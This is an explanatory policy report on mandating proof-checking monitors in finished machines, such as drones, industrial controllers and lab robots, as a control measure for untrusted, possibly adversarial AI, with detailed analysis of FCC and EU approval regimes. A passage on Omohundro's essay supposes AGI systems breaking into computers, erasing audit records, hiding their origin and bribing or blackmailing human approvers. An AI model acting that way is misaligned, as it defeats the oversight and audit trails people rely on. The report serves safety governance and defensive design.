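# Type approval of finished equipment as an alternative to chip-level enforcement

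## What is a proof-checking requirement, and why place it on finished machines?

A proof-checking requirement is a legal duty that a machine carry out certain actions, or run certain software, only after a built-in checker has verified a proof that they meet a stated rule. The checker is a small trusted program or circuit that permits or blocks the action. The rule, written precisely enough for a machine to read, is called the specification. No approval regime for equipment yet contains such a duty. The idea comes from AI safety research. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, who runs the research company Beneficial AI Research, proposed it in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) as a way to keep control of AI systems more capable than the people who use them. They treat a highly capable AI as a possible adversary, and they want the equipment it operates to refuse any command without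 a proof of safety.

A legislature could require the checker in the chip, so that every product using the chip includes it. Or it could require the checker in finished equipment, meaning the complete product a user buys, and ban the sale of drones, industrial controllers or laboratory robots without one. Finished machines seem like the easier place to start because governments already set conditions of sale for radios, machinery and cars.

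### Proof-carrying code

The underlying technique was developed for operating systems, not AI. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents a way for an operating system's kernel, the program with full control over a computer, to run code from untrusted sources safely. The method, called proof-carrying code, leaves most of the work to whoever writes the code. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, and the code's writer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof with a short validation program and loads the code only if the proof is valid.

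The policy has a procedure that reads the code and derives a logical statement from it, such that the code is safe if the statement is true. It also has a set of axioms for proving the statement, and a precondition describing the state of the computer when the code starts. Necula and Lee give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with one entry per user. Each entry holds a tag and, eight bytes further on, a data word. The kernel hands the user's code the address of that user's entry, r. The code may read both words, and may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The heart of the precondition is then

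rd(r) ∧ rd(r + 8) ∧ (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r + 8))

where rd(a) and wr(a) mean that address a is safe to read or to write. Code that writes to a neighbour's entry produces a statement containing wr(a) for some other address a. Nothing in the precondition implies that, so its author has no proof to attach.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that sort incoming network traffic. Each filter was validated once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran with no further safety checks. Tampering gains an attacker little, because altered code either fails validation or still obeys the policy. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains that the kernel's owner has to trust only the implementation of one simple algorithm and the soundness of the policy. Necula and Lee had automated proof generation for packet filters, but they counted it among the most serious obstacles to wider use.

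### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove that obstacle by finding proofs too complex for people to construct. Once proofs were easy to produce, they saw no reason to limit them to software. Their central term is "provable contract", meaning secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action takes place. Provably compliant hardware is equipment governed by such a contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that will not run programs that lack a proof. Provable meta-contracts set the rules for changing the other contracts, for instance by a vote.

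Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and spreads the virus by drone. They would put a check at every stage. The DNA synthesizer and the drone would not operate without a proof of safety, the data centre's GPUs would not run uncertified programs, and the chip factory would not sell GPUs that lacked the check.

This list combines two different demands. The GPU requires a proof about an entire program, which may be an AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the insides of neural networks look far too messy for such a proof, and they expect engineers to replace the networks with ordinary verified code. The synthesizer and the drone require a proof only about the next action, which even an AI that nobody understands can supply. This second demand is more modest and could be introduced first.

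### One command, from controller to actuator

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, built the closest working model of the sequence, for a self-driving car. It runs as follows.

1. The main controller, which may contain any amount of machine learning, selects an action: keep driving ahead.
2. It assembles a certificate containing the action and a selection of readings from the car's LiDAR, a laser distance sensor. The sensor signs each reading cryptographically, so the controller can choose among readings but cannot invent them.
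3. The certificate goes to a separate monitor, which stands between the controller and the actuators, the parts that drive and brake the car.
4. The monitor tests the readings. Every point must lie at least the stopping distance away. The points must reach the edges of the lane, and they must sit close enough together that no obstacle above a certain size fits between them.
5. If the tests succeed, the monitor passes the command on. If any of them fails, it blocks the command or substitutes a safer one.

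The team tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow. The controller filtered out the reflections from the confetti, and the monitor accepted what remained. Then they sabotaged the controller so that it also ignored plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The missing points left a hole in the certificate, the density test failed, and the monitor stopped the unsafe action. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, which made it small enough for Jackson and colleagues to prove correct by hand.

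Strictly speaking, the car's certificate holds evidence. The proof that such evidence is sufficient came earlier, when the team designed the monitor. A fresh proof for every action is what Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require of software agents, AI programs that book, pay and send messages for their users. Their gatekeeper forms the statement that the agent must prove:

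for every state s′, D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

Here i is the requested action and s is the present state. D is a model of every state the action might lead to, including intermediate states, and C is the condition that must always hold. In the travel example, C includes a budget of 2,000 euros, so an agent that has spent nothing can prove that a 900-euro booking stays within it. The agent must also prove that the model allows at least one outcome. Otherwise an action the model did not cover would pass by default.

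The same formula would work for a laboratory robot. The action might be "move the arm to this position", D a model of how the arm travels, and C the condition that the arm stays out of a marked zone while the guard door is open. However, the door may open while the checker is still running. Ciliberto and colleagues handle the equivalent problem by requiring a proof that stays valid for a set number of later control steps, after which the request expires. A robot would have far less time to spare than a travel agent. Ciliberto and colleagues have not applied the scheme to machines, and they leave its practical evaluation to later work.

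A DNA synthesizer can sit idle when the checker refuses an action, but a car at speed cannot. Jackson and colleagues admit that blocking becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky. *Planning to Stop*, a 2026 paper on robot motion, deals with this by including an emergency brake in what the checker certifies, with separate guarantees for a safe abort and a successful arrival. Approval of a moving machine would therefore have to cover the fallback as well as the checker.

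### Why the checker can be small and the AI untrusted

A formal proof is a string of symbols. With two possible symbols, there are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so there are more than 10³⁰ candidates of length 100. Finding a proof means searching these candidates as cleverly as possible. Splitting the problem into two searches of length 50 reduces the number of candidates from 2¹⁰⁰ to about 2⁵¹, but not every theorem splits so neatly, and the search can fail.

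A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, which requires no search. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a 300-line checker for Metamath, a formal language that can express mainstream mathematics. The checker's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. An engineer can read a program of that size from beginning to end, which nobody can do with a large neural network.

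This advantage does not hold for every property. Jackson and colleagues note that if a program reports that two networks of points and lines have different structures, there seems to be no quick deterministic way to confirm it, though probabilistic checks can help. A specification writer would have to limit the requirement to properties that have short proofs.

A proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it. The checker will reject every false proof a hostile AI submits, so the checker's owner need not know whether the AI is honest, competent or under someone else's control. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore let the AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. Ciliberto and colleagues go further and prove that their constraints hold for every possible agent, including malicious ones, under assumptions that do not concern the agent.

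Much depends on those assumptions, however. The checker must be correct, the model D must cover what the action can really do, the agent must have no other route to the action, and C must express what people meant. On a physical machine, the sensors and actuators must also work as assumed. An outside examiner might not be able to confirm all of this, which is harder than confirming that the checker's code is correct.

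The arrangement still appeals to anyone who approves products, because AI models change every few months and an approval office cannot start again each time. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a lower death rate than human drivers, and a change to the code invalidates the evidence. The hope is that the safety argument can rest on the checker, so that the manufacturer can retrain or replace the AI behind it. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), nobody had stated precisely when this works, and one natural and widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions.

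### Chip or finished machine?

Chip-level enforcement means building the checker, or some other restriction, into the semiconductor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most developed version. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all the data going in and out of the chip. The second processor could report on how the owner uses the chip, enforce rules, and block the chip if the owner skipped a firmware update. David Dalrymple, one of the team, originally imagined rules that the device would enforce entirely by itself, but the group concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. A circuit cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of advanced AI are not defined precisely enough to test automatically.

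Their design is for the chips that train and run the most capable AI, and they list among its limits that it could govern only the frontier of AI. But a pump or a robot arm runs on a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip that can be made without the newest factories. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes manufacturing processes from 45 to just under 90 nanometres as crucial for microcontrollers. These processes are well within mature-node production, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Response to USTR Section 301 Trade Investigation* (2025) defines as production with features of 28 nanometres or larger.

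Many firms in many countries can make control chips. Taiwan's TSMC took 69.9% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trailing-edge foundry roadmaps for GlobalFoundries, UMC, and SMIC*, but GlobalFoundries (United States), UMC (Taiwan) and SMIC (China) supply chips for cars and industrial controllers from older processes. China alone makes a third of the world's mature-node chips, which are made with older processes, according to Legis1's summary of a study by the US Congressional Research Service (2026). A country that required a checker in every control chip would therefore depend on foreign factories to fit it, and a machine builder who disliked the requirement could look for a supplier the rule didn't cover. A condition of sale on the finished machine applies wherever the chip was made.

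A chip's design also doesn't show how it will be used, because the same microcontroller can end up in a washing machine, an insulin pump or a drone. A useful specification for the pump covers doses, and one for the drone covers altitude and airspace, but none of these can be defined for the chip until somebody connects it to particular sensors and motors. The machine's manufacturer is usually the first party in the supply chain to know what the chip will control and what harm it could cause.

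Finally, the legal gate exists already. Approval regimes stand between manufacturers and buyers, and they work in three main ways:

- **Type approval** is official approval of a product design, after which the manufacturer may sell every unit built to that design.
- **Self-declaration** is the manufacturer's own statement that a product meets the rules, with no outside examiner.
- **Third-party assessment** is examination by an independent body before sale. The European Union calls such a body a notified body.

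Real regimes combine these in different ways. Examples include the equipment authorization of the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the CE marking that many products need for sale in the EU, and vehicle type approval. After a product reaches the market, authorities can also check units on sale or in use, which is called market surveillance.

The choice matters a great deal for a proof-checking requirement because a buyer can see whether a machine has a guard rail but not whether its checker has a bypass. Under self-declaration, the public would have only the manufacturer's word that there is no bypass. The approach also has a gap, because a condition of sale does not cover someone who assembles a drone from general-purpose parts for their own use.

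### The missing legal instrument

Tegmark and Omohundro are specific about the mechanism, and they put nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. They are much less specific about the law. They want global industry standards and a mandate requiring all providers of "sufficiently powerful hardware" to block code that carries no proof of compliance. They do not say how powerful is sufficient, which statute would create the mandate, who would examine the hardware, or what would happen to machines already in use.

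Their one legal comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes a company prove a new drug safe to government-appointed experts before marketing it. The comparison fits finished equipment better than their own mandate, because the FDA judges a particular product that a company wants to sell for a stated use, and a chipmaker has no stated use to offer.

The technical problems they list as unsolved are the reliability of sensors, the detection of every physically possible form of tampering, and a general mathematical treatment of hardware "from locks and motors to DNA synthesizers". These problems are most serious for physical machines, so placing the requirement on the finished machine instead of the chip does not avoid them. They also postpone formally defining "don't harm humans", arguing that simpler properties, such as denying access to anyone without valid credentials,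 would already be worth having.

In his 2025 essay *Regulating AGI*, Omohundro argues that liability law, the main tool for regulating AI so far, will fail against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Liability deters companies from causing harm by letting victims sue, but this works only if someone can trace the harm to its source. Omohundro expects AGI systems to break into computers, erase audit records and conceal where they came from. He points out that anyone can already download an open model and modify it at home, and Meta has counted over a billion downloads of its Llama models. He does not think human approval of each action would help either, because people are too slow and an AI could bribe or blackmail them.

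His alternative is to put the check at the point of action, because running a model generally harms nobody until the model acts on the world. People would write the rules in advance as provable contracts. An AI would submit each proposed action with a proof, and the contract would execute the action if and only if the proof was valid. He suggests that NIST, the US standards agency, could write contracts for general security and correctness properties. He also thinks drone and robot companies could shut out any AI that lacks a trustworthy record of its origin, which is about as close as he comes to proposing a duty on finished machines.

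The argument against liability is convincing for an anonymous attacker with a modified model, but much less so for the company that made the drone. That company has an address and a product line, so victims can sue it, including for leaving out a checker that the law required. For finished machines, liability could therefore reinforce a proof-checking requirement.

Omohundro leaves open how provable contracts would fit with existing law, and looks for guidance to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreed transactions on a blockchain. They are a limited precedent because they bind only people who choose to enter them, and someone who wants a DNA synthesizer to make a dangerous virus will not choose a restricted one. Product regulation therefore has to place the duty on the manufacturer before the sale, whether or not the buyer agrees.

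## What could FCC equipment authorization reach?

The FCC approves equipment to prevent radio interference, but its approval rules cover much more than radios. *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines a radiofrequency device as anything capable of emitting radio energy "by radiation, conduction, or other means". Every digital circuit emits a little radio energy as it switches, so the definition includes a robot arm's controller as well as a walkie-talkie.

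A legislature could in principle use this regime to require proof-checking in almost every electronic machine, but many of the most relevant machines are exempt. A federal court has also ruled that the FCC cannot use its power over equipment to control what a device does after it receives a broadcast.

### How a device gets approved

Nobody may sell, lease, advertise or import for sale a radiofrequency device that lacks a valid authorization. Exceptions include devices made solely for export, devices for the federal government, and evaluation kits sold to product developers. Separate exceptions cover home-built devices and personal imports.

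Congress gave the FCC this power in 1968. Until then the agency could act only against people already using an unauthorized device. The FCC's July 2026 order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* quotes a Senate report that called the problem of enforcing the law against users "tremendous".

eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures* describes the two routes to authorization. The easier one is the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the FCC's version of self-declaration. A company in the United States (the manufacturer, or the importer if the product comes from abroad) makes sure the product meets the technical standards, usually by measuring its emissions. It then keeps the records and starts selling, and sends the FCC a sample or the data only if the FCC asks.

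Certification is third-party assessment. An accredited laboratory tests the product, and the applicant sends the results, circuit diagrams and photographs to a telecommunication certification body, which the FCC recognises to decide applications on its behalf. The body grants the application if the equipment can comply with the technical standards and approval would serve the public interest. The product then carries an FCC ID, which combines a company code assigned by the FCC with a product code chosen by the company. One grant covers every later unit that matches the tested sample, allowing for variation in mass production, so certification is also a form of type approval.

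For market surveillance after authorization, the FCC or the certification body can ask the company for a unit, or for a voucher to collect one from a shop. The company has 21 days to respond. If the unit does not match the application, the FCC can revoke the authorization.

The laboratory measures radio performance. For a transmitter, the tests cover output power, stray emissions, and how steady the frequency stays across temperatures, typically from −30°C to +50°C. They don't assess which actions the machine's software selects.

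The rules for changes made after authorization also focus on radio emissions. A Class I permissive change does not worsen the reported radio characteristics, and the company does not have to tell anyone about it. A Class II change makes them worse but still acceptable, so the company must file test results and wait for an acknowledgement before selling the modified product. Class III covers software defined radios, whose frequency, power or type of signal depends on their software. If new software takes these outside the approved range, the company must again file test results and wait for an acknowledgement. Software changes that do not affect radio emissions require no filing, and anyone may make them, not just the manufacturer.

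Under the current rules, a checker would fall into that last group. A drone maker could certify a drone with a checker, then delete the checker in a later update without notifying the FCC, as long as the radio behaved the same. A proof-checking requirement would therefore need a new class of change, covering any change to the checker or its specification, that requires approval.

Equipment authorization rules have become harder to evade at the point of sale. In July 2026 the FCC amended its definition of marketing to include online marketplaces that list other sellers' goods and also handle storage, billing, delivery or similar services. Marketplaces will have to display the FCC ID of certified products. The FCC (2026) reports that an earlier campaign with the large platforms removed over 4 million devices. But a trade association objected that marketplaces can confirm that an ID exists but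 cannot tell, at scale, whether it belongs to the listed product. The FCC does not require platforms to verify the IDs that sellers supply.

### Vehicles, factories and laboratories

Section 15.103 of the FCC's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts several kinds of digital device from the technical standards and from authorization. The section is directly relevant to vehicles, industrial controllers and laboratory robots, all of which a proof-checking requirement might target.

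The vehicle's electronics are exempt if they are for use only in transportation vehicles, including aircraft. An industrial controller is exempt if it serves only as an electronic control or power system in an industrial plant. Public utilities have the same exemption for equipment in their own buildings.

The laboratory robot is a harder case because Section 15.103 exempts devices that serve exclusively as industrial, commercial or medical test equipment, which could describe a robot that prepares and analyses samples. The exemption fits a DNA synthesizer poorly, since a synthesizer makes material instead of testing it. A synthesizer without a radio would probably count as an ordinary digital device, and eCFR's *Equipment authorization of unintentional radiators* lets suppliers of those devices choose between declaration and certification. Few suppliers would choose certification, because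 it is slower.

So the regime exempts two of the three machines and probably lets the maker of the third declare that it complies. The operator of an exempt device has to switch it off if it causes harmful interference, but nobody examines the device before sale. The FCC's import rules don't apply to exempt devices either, according to FindLaw.

Adding a radio changes this, but only partly. eCFR's *Intentional Radiators* requires certification for equipment that transmits intentionally under the FCC's rules for unlicensed devices, such as Wi-Fi equipment, with a few exceptions for weak or unusual transmitters. Under the last paragraph of section 15.103, equipment containing several devices is exempt only if all of them qualify. If one qualifies, the rest must still comply. A factory controller with a Wi-Fi link therefore needs a certified transmitter.

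FCC certification covers the radio transmitter, not the processor that moves a robot's arm or opens a valve. Many machine builders buy the radio as a modular transmitter, a self-contained unit that its manufacturer has already certified, so an examiner may have approved the radio before anyone designed the machine around it. A law that applied only to machines with radios would cover nearly all drones and many connected robots. It would miss a factory controller connected by a network cable, and manufacturers could avoid the checker by leaving out the radio.

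These exemptions are set by regulation, so they can be changed. The FCC has already overridden them in its ban on equipment that threatens national security, which since 2023 has applied even to equipment that would otherwise need no authorization.

### The Covered List

That ban works through the Covered List, which the FCC publishes under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019. The list contains equipment and services that Congress or certain national security bodies have specifically determined pose an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of people in the United States. The FCC cannot add an entry without such a determination. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 required the FCC to stop authorizing listed equipment, and the FCC did so in 2022.

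At first the equipment entries named companies, among them Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. On 22 December 2025 the FCC added a whole class of product for the first time, all foreign-made drones and their critical components. Foreign-made routers followed on 23 March 2026. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added foreign-made power inverters, which convert direct current from sources such as solar panels into alternating current, and "advanced robotic devices". The July notice refers to power inverters in general, but the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), from October, describes the entry as covering utility-interactive inverters, which connect to the grid.

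The reasons for listing robots are close to the concerns of AI safety researchers. The national security bodies warned that attackers could manipulate a robot's data and physical operation, or commandeer it remotely. But their remedy depends on where the robot is made, so an American-made robot can get an authorization with no safeguards, while a foreign-made one needs an exception from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) even if it has a perfect checker.

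Such exceptions are called conditional approvals. In March 2026 the Department of War approved drones or components from SiFly Aviation, Mobilicom, ScoutDI and Verge Aero. Routers from Netgear, Adtran, Amazon and eero received approvals in April. According to *Covered List Roundup*, applicants have to commit to a plan for moving production of the device to the United States. This requirement is industrial policy unrelated to radio interference, and it shows how much the government can ask for in exchange for market access. The Department of War could presumably ask for a checker too, but only from foreign producers, and it would be negotiating one product or group of products at a time.

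The list might also require checkers more directly. A national security body could determine that robots without a checker pose an unacceptable risk, wherever they come from, and the FCC would then have to stop authorizing them. All the equipment entries so far depend on who made a product or where, sometimes combined with its use. An entry based on a missing safety feature would be new, and a manufacturer would surely challenge it. Examiners would also have to find out whether the feature worked, while the present entries require only facts about ownership and production.

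A checker rule could apply to new models first and leave models already on the market to a separate decision, as the FCC has done with its list. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that companies may keep importing and selling models authorized before the listing, while any new model or variant needs its own authorization. In October 2025 the FCC adopted a procedure for stopping further imports and sales of previously authorized models without revoking their authorization, so people who own one can keep using it.

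The other lesson comes from the FCC's bar on changes to equipment that later became covered, which would have stopped security patches for drones and routers already in American homes. The FCC had to waive the bar, and the waivers now run until 2029. In October 2026 it allowed hardware changes to a robot for the first time. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports that this waiver went to Intel for foreign-made factory robots. An authority that approved checkers would face the same conflict, because it would want to freeze the design it had examined but also want the manufacturer to repair any flaw within days.

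### Reaching into the box

Until recently, a company not on the FCC's Covered List could put a listed company's chip in its product and still get an authorization. In October 2025 the FCC stopped allowing this for modular transmitters. Its July 2026 Third Report and Order extends the ban to devices with any "logic-bearing hardware component" from a listed company, if the FCC would have refused the same device made entirely by that company.

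A logic-bearing hardware component is a physical part that uses digital techniques and generates and uses timing signals at more than 9,000 cycles per second. A part that uses radio-frequency energy to process data also counts. Since even a cheap microcontroller runs at millions of cycles per second, the definition covers practically every computing part in a machine. The FCC excludes housings, resistors, plain battery cells and bare motors, but a motor's driver board or a battery management system would probably qualify.

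The FCC took most of this wording from its existing definition of a digital device. The threshold of 9,000 cycles per second is the lowest frequency at which the FCC regulates interference, and the agency chose it partly to stay within its legal powers.

The FCC's main argument for looking inside the product is that security begins in the hardware. A chip runs its own built-in software (firmware) beneath the operating system, so a compromised chip can defeat encryption and other protections above it. Some of these components serve as the root of trust, the hardware that must work correctly for every other security function to work. Antivirus programs are generally not designed to find malicious logic built into a chip, and manufacturers often cannot patch it. The FCC also agreed with a commenter that someone other than the company assembling the device could compromise a chip. Buyers cannot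 inspect any of this, so the FCC made device makers bear the cost of vetting their suppliers.

Industry groups replied that the term was too vague and covered harmless parts. CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, wanted the rule limited to components that can redirect or read users' data. The FCC answered that a compromised encryption chip might do neither, yet lie dormant for years until someone triggered it. It added that hidden logic could disrupt communications without redirecting or reading any data.

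This reasoning supports regulating finished equipment. A checker is only as trustworthy as the processor it runs on, and the FCC has decided that a product's approval can depend on the origin of a chip inside it. The FCC doesn't have to regulate the sale of the chip itself, although its decision will affect chipmakers.

The rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and nine days later the FCC used it to block a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera, as Smalley (2026) reported in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*. Both contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary.

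However, the rule tests origin. An applicant certifies that the product is not prohibited, and can support this with a bill of materials, which lists the parts and their suppliers. Nobody has to open the chip or work out what its logic does. Even so, *Covered List Roundup* warns that manufacturers may struggle to comply, because there is no central list of all the companies whose components trigger the ban. Confirming that a checker blocks every unproved action would be far harder than confirming origin.

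The FCC's treatment of software is more discouraging. Commenters urged the FCC to ban listed companies' software and firmware as well. It declined, citing the lack of support in the record and "the challenges with enforcement and oversight", but left the question open and asked for views on requiring a software bill of materials. The ban would have depended only on who wrote the software, so if the FCC finds even that too hard to enforce for now, it is a long way from certifying what software does.

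The order also applies only to new authorizations, so companies may continue to import and sell products that are already authorized. Applications filed before the effective date go ahead under the old rules, unless the applicant later adds or changes a logic-bearing component. The FCC refused a long transition because manufacturers could use it to flood the market with suspect devices. A checker rule would give them a stronger incentive to do this, since some buyers would pay extra for the last machines without a checker.

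### The broadcast flag

The FCC once tried to require a built-in check that had nothing to do with interference. In November 2003 it adopted rules requiring digital television receivers made on or after 1 July 2005 to recognise the broadcast flag, a digital code that broadcasters could put in their signal. When the code was present, the receiver would have to prevent its owner from redistributing the programme. This closely resembles a proof-checking requirement, because both make a built-in check a condition of sale.

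Nine organisations representing libraries and consumers challenged the rules in *American Library Association v. FCC*. In May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, the federal appeals court in Washington unanimously struck them down. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court noted that the flag affected a receiver only after the transmission was complete.

The FCC had argued that it had broad authority over equipment used with radio and wire transmissions, even in areas it had never regulated. The judges called this "an extraordinary proposition" in a passage quoted in *Broadcast Flag Order vacated* (Solomon, 2005). They rejected the idea that an agency has "plenary authority" over an area merely because Congress has given it some authority there. EFF, a digital rights group that helped lead the case, says in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* that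 under the ruling the FCC could not regulate what happens inside a television or computer after the signal arrives.

On this reasoning, the FCC's case for requiring a checker in a robot looks weaker than its case for the broadcast flag, which at least protected broadcast programmes. A checker that keeps a robot arm out of a marked zone acts after any radio command has arrived, and it would work the same way if the command came through a cable or from the robot's own processor.

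The FCC is again taking a broad view of its powers. In its July 2026 order, it relies on section 302 of the Communications Act, which lets it regulate the interference potential of devices "consistent with the public interest", and argues that the public interest includes national security. It also relies on several parts of section 303. One concerns the "larger and more effective use of radio", which the FCC takes to include keeping dangerous devices off the air. Another lets it regulate apparatus with respect to its "external effects", which the FCC says readily include effects on national security.

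If a court accepted that last reading, a checker might fit under it, since a drone that flies into a crowd has external effects. But the statute lists "external effects" beside "the purity and sharpness of the emissions", which suggests that Congress had radio effects in mind. The FCC cites four appeals court decisions that allow it to consider national security, but those cases concerned subsidies and carriers' permission to operate, not the design of equipment. In 2024, the court that had earlier struck down the broadcast flag vacated part of the Covered List rules because the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure" was "unjustifiably broad".

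Unlike a checker rule, the component rule builds on a list that Congress created and a ban that Congress ordered, and it aims to keep communications equipment from being turned against its users. A court could uphold all of it and still find that the FCC has no authority over robot arms. The judges who struck down the broadcast flag in 2005 objected to the lack of a statute, not to the idea of a mandatory check. Congress could pass a statute for checkers, as it did for listed equipment in 2021. Without one, a court would probably strike down a checker rule for anything other than radio behaviour.

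### Locks on router software

The FCC already regulates software that controls radio behaviour. Manufacturers of software defined radios must take steps to ensure that only software approved with the radio can be loaded. The FCC has also banned a capability outright. Add-on amplifiers that work below 144 MHz must not amplify signals between 26 and 28 MHz, and must not be easy to modify so that they do.

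In *Cognitive Radio Technologies and Software Defined Radios* (2005), the FCC decided against prescribing a particular lock to enforce the software rule. Manufacturers may use electronic signatures, private download networks, codes in the hardware or anything else, provided that unintended parties cannot easily defeat it. If a radio proves easy for users to modify, the FCC expects the manufacturer to stop selling it at once and fix future production. The FCC requires a lock only if someone other than the manufacturer is expected to modify the radio's software, and it thought such radios would be a small part of the market.

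In the same order, the FCC dropped its requirement that applicants supply the radio's source code, the human-readable text of the program, on request. It had found the code "generally not useful for certification review". Applicants now submit a high-level description or flow diagram of the software and explain how they protect it. The FCC's finding is a reason to doubt that certification bodies would be able to verify checkers.

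In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software of all Wi-Fi devices in the 5 GHz band, called U-NII devices in the rules. Applicants answer the FCC's questionnaire, *U-NII Device Security*, in prose, explaining how the product prevents unauthorized changes, whether outsiders can load drivers that alter the radio settings, and what stops someone from installing a foreign version of the software.

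Many enthusiasts replace their router's firmware with open-source versions that add features or fix security holes, and they feared the rule would end this. The FCC replied, in a statement carried in Benton's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, that it wanted only to prevent interference and did not require manufacturers to block third-party firmware. But it is cheaper for a manufacturer to lock the whole device than to isolate the few radio settings it must protect. TP-Link, a large router maker, responded to the rule by blocking third-party firmware on some American models.

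In 2016 TP-Link paid $200,000 to settle with the FCC because some of its routers had let users raise the transmission power above the approved level by changing a setting. The company also agreed to look for ways to let people install third-party firmware on its 5 GHz routers while keeping the radio within its limits. The same agreement thus penalized TP-Link for weak control over transmission power and pushed it to relax overly strict limits on firmware. Manufacturers who had to fit a checker would have the same incentive to overblock, for instance by refusing all outside software and presenting that as compliance.

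Proof-carrying code could solve the router problem. Unlike an electronic signature, which shows who approved a piece of firmware, a proof would show that the firmware keeps frequency and power within the approved range, whoever wrote it. The Wi-Fi rule appears to allow a router that accepts any firmware with such a proof. This would be a modest first use of a checker, since engineers can state the specification in numbers and the subject is plainly within the FCC's authority. An examiner would still have to decide whether the checker worked, and would need more than a flow diagram to do so.

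## What could CE marking reach?

The European Union regulates machines for safety, so it could frame a proof-checking requirement as a safety rule, whereas the FCC would have to frame it as a radio rule. Machinery and radios must already carry the CE mark to be sold in the EU, and from December 2027 cybersecurity rules will extend to almost every product with a data connection. However, manufacturers usually declare compliance themselves. The laws behind the mark also mainly protect a machine's users from accidents and outside attackers, while a proof checker would sometimes have to stop the user.

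### Who examines the product

The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It follows the usual pattern for CE marking. The manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet essential health and safety requirements, compiles the technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the machine's compliance, and attaches the mark.

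There are four kinds of conformity assessment, which EU law calls modules:

- **Internal production control (module A).** The manufacturer does everything itself. This is self-declaration.
- **EU type-examination (module B) followed by production control (module C).** A notified body examines the design, and the manufacturer makes sure that every unit matches it. This is the EU's nearest equivalent to type approval for machinery.
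- **Full quality assurance (module H).** A notified body approves and audits the manufacturer's system for designing, building and testing its products.
- **Unit verification (module G).** A notified body examines one individual machine, which suits custom-built equipment.

Notified bodies are often private testing companies. A member state designates each one and reports it to the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters CE, so buyers of machinery can tell.

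Annex I of the Machinery Regulation determines which modules a manufacturer may use. The six categories in Part A, which include vehicle lifts and safety components that use machine learning, always need a notified body. Part B lists 19 more, including circular saws and presses, whose manufacturers may use module A only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Manufacturers of all other machines use module A.

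Harmonised standards supply the technical detail that the law leaves out. The essential requirements are broad (for example, control systems must prevent hazardous situations), so the Commission asks the European standards organisations to work out how to meet them. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. If the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable standard, the Commission can write common specifications with the same effect.

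Without new legislation, a standards committee could recognise proof-checking as one way to keep a robot safe. But harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer could meet the same requirement without proof-checking.

### An industrial controller and a laboratory robot

An industrial controller is a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves. It isn't machinery by itself, because the Machinery Regulation defines machinery as having linked parts, at least one of which moves. An ordinary controller gets its CE mark under the EU's electrical laws, and its manufacturer normally self-declares. A controller sold specifically to perform safety functions, such as stopping a press when a hand enters it, belongs to a Part B category called "logic units to ensure safety functions". A manufacturer that follows the standards may self-declare these controllers, but otherwise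 needs a notified body.

The equipment around the controller matters more. Machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole also count as machinery, so the firm that assembles a production line is the line's manufacturer. A duty to fit a checker would naturally fall on that firm. Under the present rules, it would normally declare the line's conformity itself.

A complete laboratory robot, such as a workstation that pipettes samples, is machinery and appears in neither part of Annex I, so its manufacturer self-declares too. A bare robot arm with no particular task is probably "partly completed machinery". It doesn't carry the CE mark under the Regulation, and whoever builds it into a working machine takes on the manufacturer's full duties. A company can't avoid those duties by shipping a robot without its software, because an assembly that lacks only its application software is still machinery.

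A checker sold separately would probably be a logic unit, which puts it in Part B. A checker built into the robot might fall outside even Part B, because Annex I's entry for built-in safety systems covers only those that use machine learning.

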